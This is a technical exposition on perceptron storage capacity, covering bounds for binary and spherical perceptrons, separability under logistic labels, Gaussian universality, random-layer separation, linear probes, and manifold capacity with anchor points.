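A fixed binary weight vector classifies P random points correctly with probability 2^(−P), and there are 2^N such vectors, so the expected number of solutions is 2^(N−P). At P = (1 + ε)N, the probability that a solution exists is at most 2^(−εN), so the capacity is at most 1. With a margin κ, the same count gives α ≤ log 2 / (−log Φ(−κ)). This bound is lower than the width bound for κ below about 0.603 and higher above it.

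The width bound does not account for this because the width does not reflect how few corners there are. A circular cone of half-angle 53 degrees has almost the same width as the corners, and its capacity really is about 4/π, so no formula that depends only on the width can be right for both sets.

### An upper bound from the volume on the sphere

Rare data sets with unusually many solutions inflate the expected count, just as they inflated the average of Gardner's volume V. Altschuler and Tikhomirov (2024), in *A Note on the Capacity of the Binary Perceptron*, avoid this by using the typical value of V. Gaussian data have no preferred direction, so rotating the cube at random does not change the problem. For a fixed data set, each corner of the rotated cube is a uniformly random point on the sphere and solves the problem with probability V. The expected number of solutions for that data set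 is 2^N·V, so almost no data set has a binary solution once the typical value of (log V)/N is below −log 2.

The formula that Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved for (log V)/N is a minimum over q, so its value at q = ½, which is ½ − ½ log 2 − α for κ = 0, is an upper limit. Setting this equal to −log 2 gives

α ≤ ½ · (1 + log 2) ≈ 0.8466,

which Altschuler and Tikhomirov round up to 0.847. They put the gap below −log 2 at a load of 0.847 at more than 0.002. Their own figures give about 0.0004, but any positive gap is enough for the proof. Krauth and Mézard had outlined the argument in 1989, before anyone had proved the volume formula. The previous explicit bound, by Kim and Roche, was 0.9963.

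### The Krauth–Mézard value

Krauth and Mézard also predicted the capacity itself. Their calculation estimates the entropy, which is the logarithm of the typical number of solutions divided by N:

E[ log 2cosh(√ψ·u) ] + α E[ log Φ(−(κ + √q·u)/√(1−q)) ] − ½ψ(1 − q).

Here u is a standard normal variable and q is again the typical overlap of two solutions. The new unknown ψ is the variance of the constraints' total pull on a single weight. A weight under a pull x has average value tanh x over the solutions, so q = E[tanh²(√ψ·u)]. A second equation, from the derivative with respect to q, determines ψ.

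Franchini, Concetti and Bardella (2026), in *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron*, rederive the expression in a way that explains its three terms. The first term is the effect of adding one weight, the second is the effect of adding α constraints, and the third corrects for the rescaling of the old interactions when the system grows.

The number of solutions is a whole number, so its logarithm cannot be negative when a solution exists. The predicted capacity is therefore the load at which the entropy reaches zero. At κ = 0 this happens at α ≈ 0.8331, with q ≈ 0.564 and ψ ≈ 2.576. Just before the last solutions disappear, two typical solutions still disagree on about 22 per cent of their weights, whereas on the sphere the solutions shrink to a single direction.

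The width bound appears when we ignore the sign of the entropy and let q approach 1, as we did for the sphere. With ε = 1 − q and the best ψ for each ε, the leading part of the expression is

(2/π − α·f(κ)) / (2ε).

The 2/π here is the squared width of the cube's corners divided by N; for the sphere it was 1. The coefficient is zero exactly at the width bound. *Uniqueness of Replica-symmetric Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (2025) proves that, for κ ≥ 0, the equations for q and ψ have exactly one solution at every load below this bound and none at or above it. At κ = 0, the solutions for loads between 0.833 and 1.273 have negative entropy, so they correspond to no actual weights. On the sphere, the log-volume can fall without limit, so the calculation can continue until q reaches 1.

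Stojnic's figures show how the predicted capacity compares with the two simple bounds at other margins.

| Margin κ | Width bound | Counting bound | Krauth–Mézard value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.52 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

### From prediction to theorem

The usual way to prove that solutions exist is to show that the average of the squared number of solutions is at most a constant multiple of the square of the average number. This fails for binary weights because, as Huang (2024) explains in *Capacity Threshold for the Ising Perceptron*, the solutions for each data set lie around a centre that is away from the origin and varies between data sets. Data sets with atypical centres dominate both averages.

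Ding and Sun (2025), whose result first appeared in 2018, dealt with this for the lower bound. They approximated the centre with approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm, and counted only solutions in the expected position relative to it. For κ = 0 and any load below the Krauth–Mézard value, they proved that a solution exists with probability above some positive constant. Xu, and later Nakajima and Sun, proved that the transition is sharp, so this probability tends to one. The lower bound assumed a numerical condition, that an explicit function of one variable is negative except at two known zeros, where it has the right slope and curvature.

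An upper bound must account for every solution. Huang chooses the centre first and then draws data consistent with it. The expected number of solutions is easy to calculate in this artificial model, and Huang proves that an event with exponentially small probability there is also very unlikely for ordinary random data. It follows that no solution exists above the Krauth–Mézard value, provided that an explicit function of two variables is never positive.

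Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified both conditions by computer, using interval arithmetic, which carries guaranteed upper and lower limits through every calculation. Huang's condition was harder to verify because it covers an infinite plane, and the function equals zero at one point and approaches zero far away in some directions. Shmalo changed coordinates to map the plane into a bounded convex region, which a computer can check cell by cell, and treated the neighbourhood of the zero separately. Some constants in an early version of Ding and Sun's paper failed the stricter arithmetic, and Shmalo supplied a corrected argument.

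Together these results prove that the capacity at κ = 0 is the Krauth–Mézard value, which lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. The theorem covers Gaussian inputs and many others, including inputs with ±1 entries. For other margins, Huang's upper bound still depends on numerical conditions that these verifications do not cover.

### Negative margins on the sphere

A classifier with a negative margin may leave points on the wrong side of the hyperplane, but by no more than |κ|. Each signed point then excludes a cap of the sphere smaller than a hemisphere, and the solutions are the weight vectors on the sphere that lie outside every cap.

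With a negative margin, the set of solutions w on the sphere can be disconnected. For example, take the signed points (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the plane with κ = −0.5. The second coordinate of w must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which leaves two separate 60-degree arcs, centered at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The midpoint of these two centers is the origin, which is not on the sphere. With a positive margin, each point confines w to a cap smaller than a hemisphere, and the intersection of such caps is always connected.

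The upper bound 1/f(κ) still holds. Stojnic (2023), in *Fl RDT based ultimate lowering of the negative spherical perceptron capacity*, notes that Talagrand conjectured this bound before Stojnic proved it. The other half of the argument has no replacement, and the proof of the replica-symmetric assumption fails because it relied on convexity.

Physicists handle such cases with replica symmetry breaking, which allows the overlaps between solutions to differ, as they do when solutions form separate clusters. One-step replica symmetry breaking divides the n replicas into groups of size m, with overlap q₁ within a group and a smaller overlap q₀ between groups. In the limit n → 0, m becomes a number between 0 and 1, and the equations determine it along with the overlaps. Further steps divide each group into smaller groups.

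### Lifted comparison inequalities

Stojnic calls his use of Gordon's inequality random duality theory. The lifted version compares averages of an exponential instead of the min-max values themselves. As before, let ξ be the min-max value that is at most zero exactly when a classifier exists. For every c > 0,

E[e^(−cξ)] ≤ e^(−c²/2) · E[e^(c·max h·w)] · E[e^(−c·‖(g + κ**1**)₊‖)],

apart from a correction that is negligible for large N and c of order √N. The maximum is over w in W. The factor e^(−c²/2) comes from the extra normal variable that Gordon's comparison adds to the original problem. In the ordinary comparison this variable averages to zero and has no effect, but here it tightens the bound. The left-hand side is at least the probability that a classifier exists, so that probability vanishes whenever some c makes the right-hand side tend to zero.

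Write c = a√N. For binary weights, E[e^(a|hᵢ|)] = 2e^(a²/2)Φ(a), and the exponentials cancel to leave

(2Φ(a))^N · E[e^(−a√N·‖(g + κ**1**)₊‖)].

For small a, this gives the width bound. For large a, the first factor approaches 2^N and the second approaches Φ(−κ)^P, the probability that no entry of g + κ**1** is positive. Their product is the expected number of solutions, so the lifted inequality also gives the counting bound. Stojnic finds that the best choice of a jumps from one extreme to the other at κ ≈ 0.603, where the two bounds cross.

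On the sphere, the best value of a is zero for margins down to about −0.622, so lifting does not improve the bound there. Below that, an intermediate value is best. At κ = −1.5, the best a is about 2.53, which lowers the bound from 43.77 to 37.36. The replica-symmetric prediction is also 43.77, so the lifted bound proves that replica symmetry must break at this margin.

Full lifting splits g and h into independent layers and averages over the layers one at a time, with a separate exponent for each. This is the nested structure of replica symmetry breaking. Stojnic reports the following capacities for the sphere.

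| Level | κ = −0.5 | κ = −1 | κ = −1.5 | κ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width bound | 4.770 | 13.27 | 43.77 | 173.4 |
| Partly lifted, one exponent | 4.770 | 12.78 | 37.36 | 126.2 |
| Full second level | 4.701 | 12.32 | 36.57 | 125.4 |
| Full third level | 4.698 | 12.29 | 36.40 | 124.8 |

He describes the last improvement as about 0.1 per cent, but the table gives 0.06 per cent at κ = −0.5 and nearly 0.5 per cent at κ = −1.5 and −2. For binary weights, the full second level already gives the Krauth–Mézard value at every margin he tried, and he found no further change at the third level.

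The width bound and the partly lifted bound are theorems. The only numerical step is evaluating an explicit formula, and choosing *a* poorly weakens the bound but does not invalidate it. For the full levels, however, Stojnic's theorem equates the capacity with the lifted formula under a set of technical assumptions that he calls the complete frame. The theorem also requires parameters that satisfy a system of equations, which he solves numerically. He judges how many levels are enough from the shrinking improvements.

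For binary weights at κ = 0, the proofs by Ding and Sun, Huang and Shmalo independently confirm Stojnic's number. He cites no such proof for negative margins on the sphere, so at κ = −1.5 the proven bound is 37.36, and 36.40 is a conditional estimate. At very negative margins the partly lifted bound is nearly enough by itself, because later work he cites shows that it has the correct leading-order behaviour as κ tends to minus infinity.

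## Labels that depend on the inputs, and inputs that are not Gaussian

The capacity of 2 assumes random labels, and the geometric proofs also assume a randomly oriented subspace. Most real data meet neither condition. The labels usually depend on the inputs, which makes the points easier to separate. The inputs are also rarely Gaussian, which makes little difference at zero margin but can matter a great deal at a nonzero margin.

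### Labels that carry a signal

Logistic regression is the standard model for labels that depend on the inputs. It assumes a true weight vector w₀ and gives a point x the label +1 with probability σ(w₀·x), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). For Gaussian inputs, w₀·x is a normal variable, and its standard deviation γ measures the strength of the signal. The labels are fair coin tosses at γ = 0 and approach the sign of w₀·x as γ grows.

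Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, proved that separability still ends abruptly at a certain load. Let X be a standard normal variable, let Y be +1 with probability σ(γX) and −1 otherwise, and let V = XY. Let Z be a second standard normal variable, independent of V (in this section Z is no longer the matrix of signed points). For large N and P, the data are separable with high probability if

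N/P > h(γ) = min over t of E[ (tV − Z)₊² ],

and inseparable with high probability if N/P is below h(γ). The capacity is therefore 1/h(γ).

Without a signal, V is a standard normal variable, so tV − Z is normal with variance 1 + t². The mean square of its positive part is half the variance, (1 + t²)/2. This is smallest at t = 0, where it equals ½, so the capacity is 2 as before.

Averaging over Z alone gives f(tV), where f is the function from the margin formula. With a signal, V is more often positive than negative, and the best t is negative. A separating hyperplane can use the direction of w₀ to add |t|V to each point's margin, so the other N − 1 directions only have to reach a margin of −|t|V. Points whose labels contradict the signal have a negative V and face a stricter margin, which limits how large |t| can usefully be. Evaluating the formula numerically gives these values.

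| Signal γ | Labels that agree with w₀ | h(γ) | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.439 | 2.28 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.345 | 2.90 |
| 5 | 89% | 0.185 | 5.4 |

A weak signal raises the capacity only slightly, by 14 per cent at γ = 1, even though two thirds of the labels then agree with w₀. For strong signals, the number of points needed to make the data inseparable grows in proportion to γN, according to *Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model* (2026).

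Unequal label frequencies also raise the capacity if the classifier has a threshold. When 90 per cent of the labels are +1 and the labels are independent of the inputs, Candès and Sur's formula gives a transition at N/P = 0.255, a load of about 3.9. Candès and Sur simulated this case with 50 data sets of 4,000 points per setting. Every data set was separable when N/P was above 0.28, and none was separable when N/P was below 0.24.

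The proof uses the kinematic formula. Gaussian inputs have the same distribution after any rotation, so we can rotate the space until w₀ lies along the first coordinate axis. The first column of the matrix of signed points then holds P independent copies of V. The other N − 1 columns are standard Gaussian and independent of the first, so they span a uniformly random subspace L. Apart from an exponentially unlikely case, the data are separable when L meets the cone of all sums of an orthant vector and a multiple of the first column.

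The statistical dimension of this cone is P minus the average squared distance from the cone to a Gaussian vector Z with P entries. For a fixed multiple t, the best orthant vector cancels every positive entry of Z − tV and leaves entries of size (tV − Z)₊. Minimising over t gives an average squared distance of about P·h(γ), so the statistical dimension is about P(1 − h(γ)). The threshold is N + P(1 − h(γ)) = P, or N/P = h(γ).

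### Why separable data have no maximum-likelihood estimate

Candès and Sur asked when logistic regression has a maximum-likelihood estimate. The log-likelihood of a weight vector w is the sum of −log(1 + e^(−y w·x)) over all points x with labels y. Every term is negative and approaches zero only as y w·x tends to infinity. If w separates the data, lengthening it increases y w·x for every point, which always raises the likelihood. Separable data therefore have no maximum-likelihood estimate, as in Han and Ren's result.

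In the earlier separable example, the weight vector w = (c, 0) has inner products 2c, c and c with the signed points. Its log-likelihood is −0.75 at c = 1, −0.013 at c = 5 and −0.00009 at c = 10. The log-likelihood keeps rising towards zero without reaching it, so a fitting program will lengthen w until it meets its stopping rule. If every direction puts at least one point strictly on the wrong side, lengthening w eventually lowers the log-likelihood without limit, and a finite maximum exists. The borderline case, where the points can be separated only if some lie on the boundary, has probability zero for Gaussian inputs.

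*Phase transitions for the existence of unregularized M-estimators in single index models* (2025) extends the analysis to other kinds of labels. In Poisson regression, where the labels are counts, the fit to a point with count zero keeps improving as the linear predictor moves in one direction, but the fit to a point with a positive count eventually worsens in either direction. An estimate can therefore fail to exist only if some direction is perpendicular to every point with a positive count, which is a far stricter condition than separability.

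### What the distribution of the inputs changes

With random labels and no margin, Cover's count requires only that the inputs be in general position, so the capacity is 2 for almost any continuous distribution of inputs. *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues, 2022) states the condition as full rank, which is too weak. A data set in which every point occurs twice can have full rank, but random labelling will almost certainly give the two copies of some point opposite labels, which no linear classifier can fit.

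The capacity at a positive margin depends on more than whether the inputs are in general position. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian but half of the coordinates have almost no variance. An invertible rescaling restores equal variances without affecting separability, so the capacity at zero margin is still 2. But at κ = 1 the low-variance coordinates contribute almost nothing to the margin, and the capacity falls from 0.52 with equal variances to about 0.26.

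The covariance of the inputs therefore matters once there is a margin, but higher moments often do not. Researchers use the term Gaussian universality when replacing the inputs with Gaussian ones of the same mean and covariance leaves the result unchanged in high dimensions. The usual reason is the central limit theorem. If w·x is a sum of many small contributions, it is nearly normal whatever the distribution of each.

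Proving this for margins is harder than for average losses, because a single atypical point can greatly reduce a margin while hardly changing an average. Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality of max-margin classifiers*, solved the problem by showing that the number of supporting points is proportional to P, so no small group of points determines the classifier. They proved that the separability threshold, the largest margin and the test error all match those of a Gaussian model when the inputs have independent entries or are the outputs of a random layer, which multiplies Gaussian data by a random matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each entry. The function must be smooth with bounded derivatives, and two of its Gaussian averages must be zero, as they are for odd functions. The proof therefore does not cover the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with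 zero, although simulations suggest that the result still holds for it.

Gerace and colleagues showed that the clusters in real images, which a single Gaussian lacks, often don't matter when the labels are random. They proved that, for any convex loss with the usual symmetry between labels, the minimum training loss on a mixture of Gaussian clouds with the same covariance equals that on one Gaussian cloud. Random labels are unrelated to the clouds, so the positions of the centres don't help to fit the labels.

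They also passed images from three standard datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) through fixed transformations and gave them random labels. The training losses were indistinguishable from the Gaussian prediction. The equal-covariance condition does matter, though, since two clouds with very different covariances in 900 dimensions gave a slightly different loss from a single Gaussian.

### Where universality fails

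Universality fails more easily when the labels depend on the inputs, because a good classifier then depends more on particular directions, and the central limit theorem may not apply to projections onto them. Suppose one coordinate equals 1.5y + e, where y is the label and e is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The coordinate is 0.5 or 2.5 for positive points and −0.5 or −2.5 for negative ones, so it separates the classes at every load. If e is a standard normal variable instead, the class means and variances are the same, but about 7 per cent of the points fall on the wrong side of zero, and if the other coordinates are pure noise, the data become inseparable at a high enough load.

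Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, studied inputs built from many independent factors, a few of which carry the label. They proved that training and test performance match the Gaussian prediction if those few factors are normal within each class. The remaining factors can have almost any distribution.

The lengths of the points can also matter. With random labels they are irrelevant at zero margin, because multiplying a point by a positive number does not move it across a hyperplane through the origin. In logistic regression, however, longer points have more predictable labels. Tang and Ye (2019), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate*, extended Candès and Sur's formula to inputs with uniformly random directions and many distributions of length. In simulations with 1,000 points, the predicted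 values of N/P were within 0.03 of the observed ones for gamma, Pareto and half-normal lengths, at both signal strengths they tabulate. For log-normal lengths at γ = 1, the predicted value was 0.497 and the observed value was 0.380. Tang and Ye attribute this discrepancy to the fact that a log-normal distribution is not determined by its moments. Their proof also treats the relevant subspace as uniformly oriented, which it is not when lengths vary widely, so the evidence for the formula comes mostly from the simulations.

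For clustered data, whether the Gaussian result holds depends on how the labels relate to the clusters. Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need*, generated labels from a noisy linear function whose direction was unrelated to the clusters. Using replica formulas that they did not formally prove, they found that clusters with equal covariance have the same separability threshold as a single Gaussian. Images passed through a random layer also matched the prediction. When they aligned the labels even slightly with the cluster centres, the training error differed from the Gaussian value.

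Those experiments used real images with artificial labels. Real labels, such as which digit an image shows, tend to follow the clusters. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) reports a test with real labels, in which a classifier had to distinguish the digits 3 and 6 from 4 and 7 using raw pixels. Performance was substantially different on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance, and the classifier's scores on the real images were clearly not normally distributed. The Gaussian theory is therefore a good guide to how much a classifier can memorise, but is much less reliable for predicting how well it performs on a real task.

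### Making fixed sets separable with random layers

The randomness can also come from a network applied to fixed data, instead of from the data or the labels. In *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021) ask how wide a network with random weights must be to make two sets linearly separable. The sets lie in the unit ball at least a distance δ apart, but may be intertwined in any way. Two ReLU layers with Gaussian weights and uniformly random thresholds are enough, and Gaussian width determines how many neurons the proof requires.

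The argument starts by covering both sets with small balls, whose radius is of order δ² up to a factor that depends on the range of the thresholds. Each neuron in the first layer corresponds to a random hyperplane, and its output is zero on one side. A random hyperplane has a reasonable chance of passing between two given points a distance δ apart, so the number of neurons needed to separate every pair of ball centres from opposite sets grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs. For any small piece of the first set and any ball centre in the second set, some neurons are zero at the centre of the piece and positive at the other centre. Adding the outputs of all the neurons that are zero at the centre of the piece gives a hyperplane that separates it from every ball centre in the second set. Because the layer roughly preserves distances between nearby points, the hyperplane also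 separates the full piece from the full second set.

After the first layer, each piece of the first set can be separated from the whole second set, but each piece may need its own hyperplane. The second layer needs, for each piece, a neuron that is positive on that piece and zero on the second set. Adding the outputs of these neurons separates the two sets.

Finding such neurons at random is the expensive step. The proof's lower bound on the chance that a random hyperplane separates two sets falls exponentially with the squared Gaussian width of their differences. The required width of the second layer therefore grows exponentially with the squared widths of the original sets. Up to constants, the width of a set is at most

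(largest width of any piece within one ball) + √(log of the number of balls).

The first term, the localised Gaussian width, measures how complicated the set is at small scales, and the second accounts for its overall extent. The required layer size is exponential in d for sets that fill the unit ball in d dimensions, but exponential only in k for sets in a moderate number of k-dimensional subspaces, however large d is.

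Making sets separable thus requires many more dimensions than keeping them separable. By Gordon's theorem, two disjoint convex sets stay separable under a random projection to a number of dimensions proportional to a squared width, rather than exponential in it.

The result is best read as a scaling law because it gives a sufficient width with unspecified constants, and the exponent contains a factor of δ⁻⁸, which is already 256 at δ = 0.5. For finite sets of points, Dirksen and colleagues note that the number of neurons in other constructions need only grow roughly in proportion to the number of points, and they expect the dependence on δ can be improved.

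### What a perfect linear probe shows

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's internal activations, usually to test whether they encode some property of the input. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons and we have 5,000 labelled examples, such as sentences marked true or false. The load is 5,000/4,096, or about 1.22, well below 2.

If the activations are in general position, Cover's count gives the fraction of labellings that a probe can fit perfectly, which equals the probability that 4,999 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than 4,096 heads. The expected number of heads is about 2,500 and the standard deviation is about 35, so fewer than one labelling in 10⁴⁸⁰ cannot be fitted perfectly. A probe can fit shuffled labels or coin tosses as well as it fits the true labels, so a training accuracy of 100 per cent is no evidence of what the network encodes. Because the classes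 are separable, an unregularised logistic probe would also have no maximum-likelihood estimate.

A perfect fit to random labels is also no evidence of accuracy on new examples. Cover showed that below a load of 2, the label of a new random point almost always remains ambiguous. Kabán and Durrant (2017), in *Structure-aware error bounds for linear classification with the zero-one loss*, cite a more general result: without further assumptions, the gap between training and test error can be of order √(N/P), up to logarithmic factors. Here that is about 0.9, which rules out almost no value of the test error. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would take about 410,000 examples.

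Real activations may not be in general position. If they lie exactly in a subspace of 1,000 dimensions, the probe has a capacity of at most about 2,000 examples and could not fit 5,000 random labels. This limit doesn't apply if the activations only lie close to such a subspace, because at zero margin the probe can use tiny variations in the remaining directions by giving them large weights. A penalty on the length of w discourages large weights, so a regularised probe may fail to fit random labels that an unregularised one would fit.

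Measuring accuracy on held-out examples avoids the problem, because a probe trained on random labels scores about 50 per cent on them. More training examples also help. With balanced random labels, the chance of a perfect fit falls to one half at 8,192 examples. If 90 per cent of the examples share a label, the limit for Gaussian activations and a probe with a threshold is about 16,000. In both cases, a perfect fit to 20,000 examples would be strong evidence that the labels are related to the activations.

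## Manifold capacity, or separating whole classes instead of points

An image-recognition network responds slightly differently to every picture of a dog. Its responses to all such pictures form a set in N-dimensional space, and a linear classifier that recognises dogs must put the whole set on one side of its hyperplane. Researchers in this field call this set a manifold, whether or not it is smooth. The manifold capacity is the largest load P/N at which a linear classifier can separate P manifolds, each given one random label.

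A manifold can contain infinitely many points, so counting them doesn't help. Only its convex hull matters, because a linear classifier that gets two points of a class right also gets every point between them right.

### Random classes of a fixed shape

Chung and colleagues give all P classes the same shape M and place the copies at random. Each copy lies in a flat D-dimensional subspace that misses the origin. A point of the class then has D + 1 coordinates (s, 1), where s is its position within M and the final 1 is the distance of the flat subspace from the origin. All lengths are relative to this distance. The point itself is

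x = s₁u₁ + … + s_D u_D + u_{D+1},

where the D + 1 axes u are independent random vectors whose entries are Gaussian with variance 1/N. When N is large compared with D, the axes have length close to 1 and are nearly perpendicular.

Suppose the class has label y and w has squared length N, as in Gardner's convention. For every point of the class, the label times the inner product with w is V·(s, 1), where V consists of the D + 1 numbers Vᵢ = y w·uᵢ. The margin on the class therefore depends on w only through V. The classifier achieves margin κ on the class if V·(s, 1) ≥ κ for every s in M.

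Following Gardner's replica calculation, Chung and colleagues obtain

1/α(κ) = E[ min ‖V − T‖² over all V that achieve the margin κ ],

where T is a standard Gaussian vector with D + 1 entries. For D = 0 the class is a point, and the formula reduces to 1/α = E[(κ − T)₊²], the margin formula f(κ) from before. We write α₀(κ) = 1/f(κ) for this capacity of points.

### Inverse capacity is a statistical dimension

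Let K be the cone generated by the points (s, 1). At zero margin, the allowed vectors V form the dual cone of K. The distance from T to a cone is the length of T's projection onto the polar of that cone, and the polar of the dual is the mirror image of K. Reflecting a cone does not change its statistical dimension, so the average squared distance is

1/α(0) = δ(K).

Chung and colleagues describe this geometry using a conic decomposition, which splits −T into a part in K and a perpendicular part in the polar cone of K.

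The formula can also be derived without replicas. Stacking the vectors V of all P classes gives one vector with P(D + 1) entries. This vector is a linear function of w, and the matrix of that function has independent Gaussian entries because the random labels only reverse signs. As w varies, the stacked vector ranges over a random N-dimensional subspace. If N is at least P(D + 1), this subspace is the whole space and every labelling is separable. A classifier exists when the subspace intersects the interior of a product of P dual cones. For points, K is a ray and the product is the positive orthant, so the manifold problem is the earlier capacity problem with a different cone.

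By the rules that Amelunxen and colleagues collected, the dual of K has statistical dimension D + 1 − δ(K), and the product of P copies has P times as much. Their kinematic formula then puts the threshold at

N + P(D + 1 − δ(K)) = P(D + 1), or N = P·δ(K).

So each class uses up δ(K) dimensions, just as each point used up half a dimension.

The escape theorem gives a guarantee at finite N. As with points, a classifier exists if the orthogonal complement of the random subspace misses a polar cone. The complement has codimension N, and the cone is now the product of P copies of K, up to reflection. The squared width of that product is at most P·δ(K). Therefore, if √(P·δ(K)) is below a_N, the average length of a Gaussian vector in N dimensions, the chance that no classifier exists is at most exp(−(a_N − √(P·δ(K)))²/2). This bound depends on the dimension D only through δ(K). The replica calculation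 holds D fixed while N grows without limit, so it does not cover classes whose dimension is close to N.

Chung and colleagues present their formula as proved and exact for large N, but their derivation assumes replica symmetry. At zero margin, the result can be proved without this assumption by using the kinematic formula. For κ > 0, the two-sided argument with Gordon's inequality still works. A vector of multipliers in K for each class replaces the single nonnegative multiplier for each point, but the set of multipliers is still convex, and lengthening w still never lowers a positive margin.

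### Checking the formula on simple shapes

| Class | Cone K | 1/α at zero margin |
|---|---|---|
| Point | Ray | 1/2 |
| Segment of half-length R | Wedge of angle 2 arctan R | 1/2 + (2/π) arctan R |
| Ball of radius 1 | Circular cone, half-angle 45° | (D + 1)/2 |
| Ball of radius R | Circular cone, half-angle arctan R | about (1 + DR²)/(1 + R²) |
| Whole flat subspace | Half-space | D + 1/2 |

Every entry comes from the statistical dimensions listed earlier. The approximate entry uses the corrected formula for circular cones, which applies only to cones that are neither very narrow nor very wide. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, had already found the values for segments and for balls of radius 1 by evaluating replica integrals, and their values agree exactly with the entries here. Their simulations of segments in 200 dimensions also closely matched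 the predicted capacity.

When R = 1, the endpoints of each segment are the sum and the difference of two independent Gaussian vectors, so they are independent too. Separating P such segments is as hard as separating 2P random points, which gives a capacity of 1 instead of 2.

The first and last rows bound all other cases. Every K contains a ray and lies inside a half-space, so 1/α is between 1/2 and D + 1/2. Chung and colleagues derive the same bounds from Cover's count. If a class fills its whole flat subspace, w must be perpendicular to all D directions within it. P classes take up PD dimensions, leaving N − PD dimensions in which to separate P points. This is possible up to P = 2(N − PD), or P/N = 2/(2D + 1). For D = 10, the capacity is at least 2/21, however large the classes are.

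### Anchor points

The capacity formula does not give equal weight to all points of a class. Every point s of the convex hull confines V to a half-space. To enter it, T must move a distance equal to its shortfall from the margin divided by the length of (s, 1). Because the hull contains every weighted average of its points, the distance from T to the whole allowed set is the largest of these individual distances. With T = (t, t₀), this gives

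min ‖V − T‖² = max over s in the hull of (κ − t₀ − t·s)₊² / (1 + ‖s‖²).

The point s̃ that attains the maximum is the anchor point. (If there is no shortfall, Chung and colleagues define it as the point with the smallest t·s.)

For the segment from −1 to 1 at zero margin, three choices of T show what can happen:

- T = (0.5, 1) is already in the allowed set. The squared distance is zero, and the class lies clear of the hyperplane.
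- T = (1, 0) has its anchor at the endpoint s = −1, with squared distance 1/2. The class touches the hyperplane at that end.
- T = (0.5, −1) has its anchor inside the segment, at s = −0.5, with squared distance 1.25. The nearest allowed V is the zero vector, so the whole segment lies in the hyperplane.

In the full problem, T is the combined effect of all the other classes. The max-margin w is a weighted sum of one signed anchor point from each class, so replacing every class with its anchor point would leave w unchanged. A class's anchor point changes, however, when the other classes are placed differently. Clark and Sompolinsky use this picture to extend their short derivation to manifolds. The other classes contribute T, the class's own anchor point contributes a positive multiple of (s̃, 1), and the sum must achieve the margin. As with points, ignoring the readjustment of the other classes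 does not affect the capacity.

Chung and colleagues summarise the anchor points with two numbers. The anchor radius R_M is the root mean square length of s̃. The anchor dimension D_M is the average of (t·ŝ)², where ŝ is the unit vector along s̃. D_M measures how closely the anchor follows the random direction t and is at most D. A ball's anchor always points opposite to t, so D_M = D. Its anchor radius is slightly below R, because the anchor is inside the ball whenever the whole ball lies in the hyperplane.

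### Support dimension and intrinsic volumes

A class may touch the margin hyperplane at a single point, along an edge or along a larger face. Chung and colleagues define the support dimension k as the dimension of the space spanned by this face and the origin. It is 0 for a class that doesn't touch the hyperplane, 1 for one that touches it at a single point and D + 1 for one that lies entirely in it.

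If M is a polytope, the projection of −T onto K lies on a face of dimension k. At zero margin, the probabilities of the values of k are therefore the conic intrinsic volumes of K, and the mean support dimension is δ(K) = 1/α. At capacity, the support dimensions of the P classes add up to N, the number of free weights. For points, k is 0 or 1, which gives the earlier result that the number of supporting points approaches N as the margin tends to zero.

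The cross-polytope, which has corners at distance R in both directions along each of D axes, shows the same pattern. For very large R at zero margin, Chung and colleagues find k = D + 1 for half of the classes and k = D for the other half. The mean is D + 1/2, which matches the bound for whole subspaces. The rule does not hold for smooth shapes. High-dimensional balls of radius 1 almost all touch the hyperplane at a single point, but each uses up (D + 1)/2 dimensions because its curvature limits how far w can turn.

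### Width as an extra margin

If a class is small, the factor 1 + ‖s‖² is close to 1 and the anchor is simply the point of M with the smallest t·s. Let h be the largest value of −t·s over M. The squared distance is then about (κ + h − t₀)₊². The average of h is the Gaussian width ω(M), and h rarely strays far from it. Averaging over t₀ as well gives f(κ + ω(M)), so

α(κ) ≈ α₀(κ + ω(M)).

Separating small classes is about as hard as separating their centres with an extra margin of ω(M). This margin is the typical distance from the centre of a class to its point nearest the hyperplane.

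The error is easy to bound. Suppose every point of M has ‖s‖ ≤ R. Dividing by 1 + R² instead of 1 + ‖s‖² can only lower the result. Since h changes by at most R times the change in t, its variance is at most R², and since the second derivative of f is at most 2, this variation adds at most R² to the average. Therefore

f(κ + ω(M)) / (1 + R²) ≤ 1/α(κ) ≤ f(κ + ω(M)) + R².

The bounds hold in any number of dimensions, but small classes reduce the capacity noticeably only if D is large, because ω(M) is at most R√D.

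For a ball with D = 25 and R = 0.1, the width is 0.495 and α₀(0.495) is about 0.97. The bounds put the capacity at zero margin between 0.958 and 0.977, and the replica integral gives 0.974. In 1,000 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate about 974 of these balls, compared with 2,000 points. Capacity falls this much even at this small radius, a tenth of the R = 1 at which it would be 2/26. The table's approximation for circular cones would give 0.81, which is too low because this cone is too narrow for the approximation to be accurate.

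Capacity depends on a manifold's shape as well as its size. A ball with D = 100 and R = 0.1 has a width of about 1.0 and a capacity of about 0.52. The cross-polytope with the same D and R has a width of about 0.28, because a random direction rarely lines up with one of its 200 corners, and its capacity is about 1.3.

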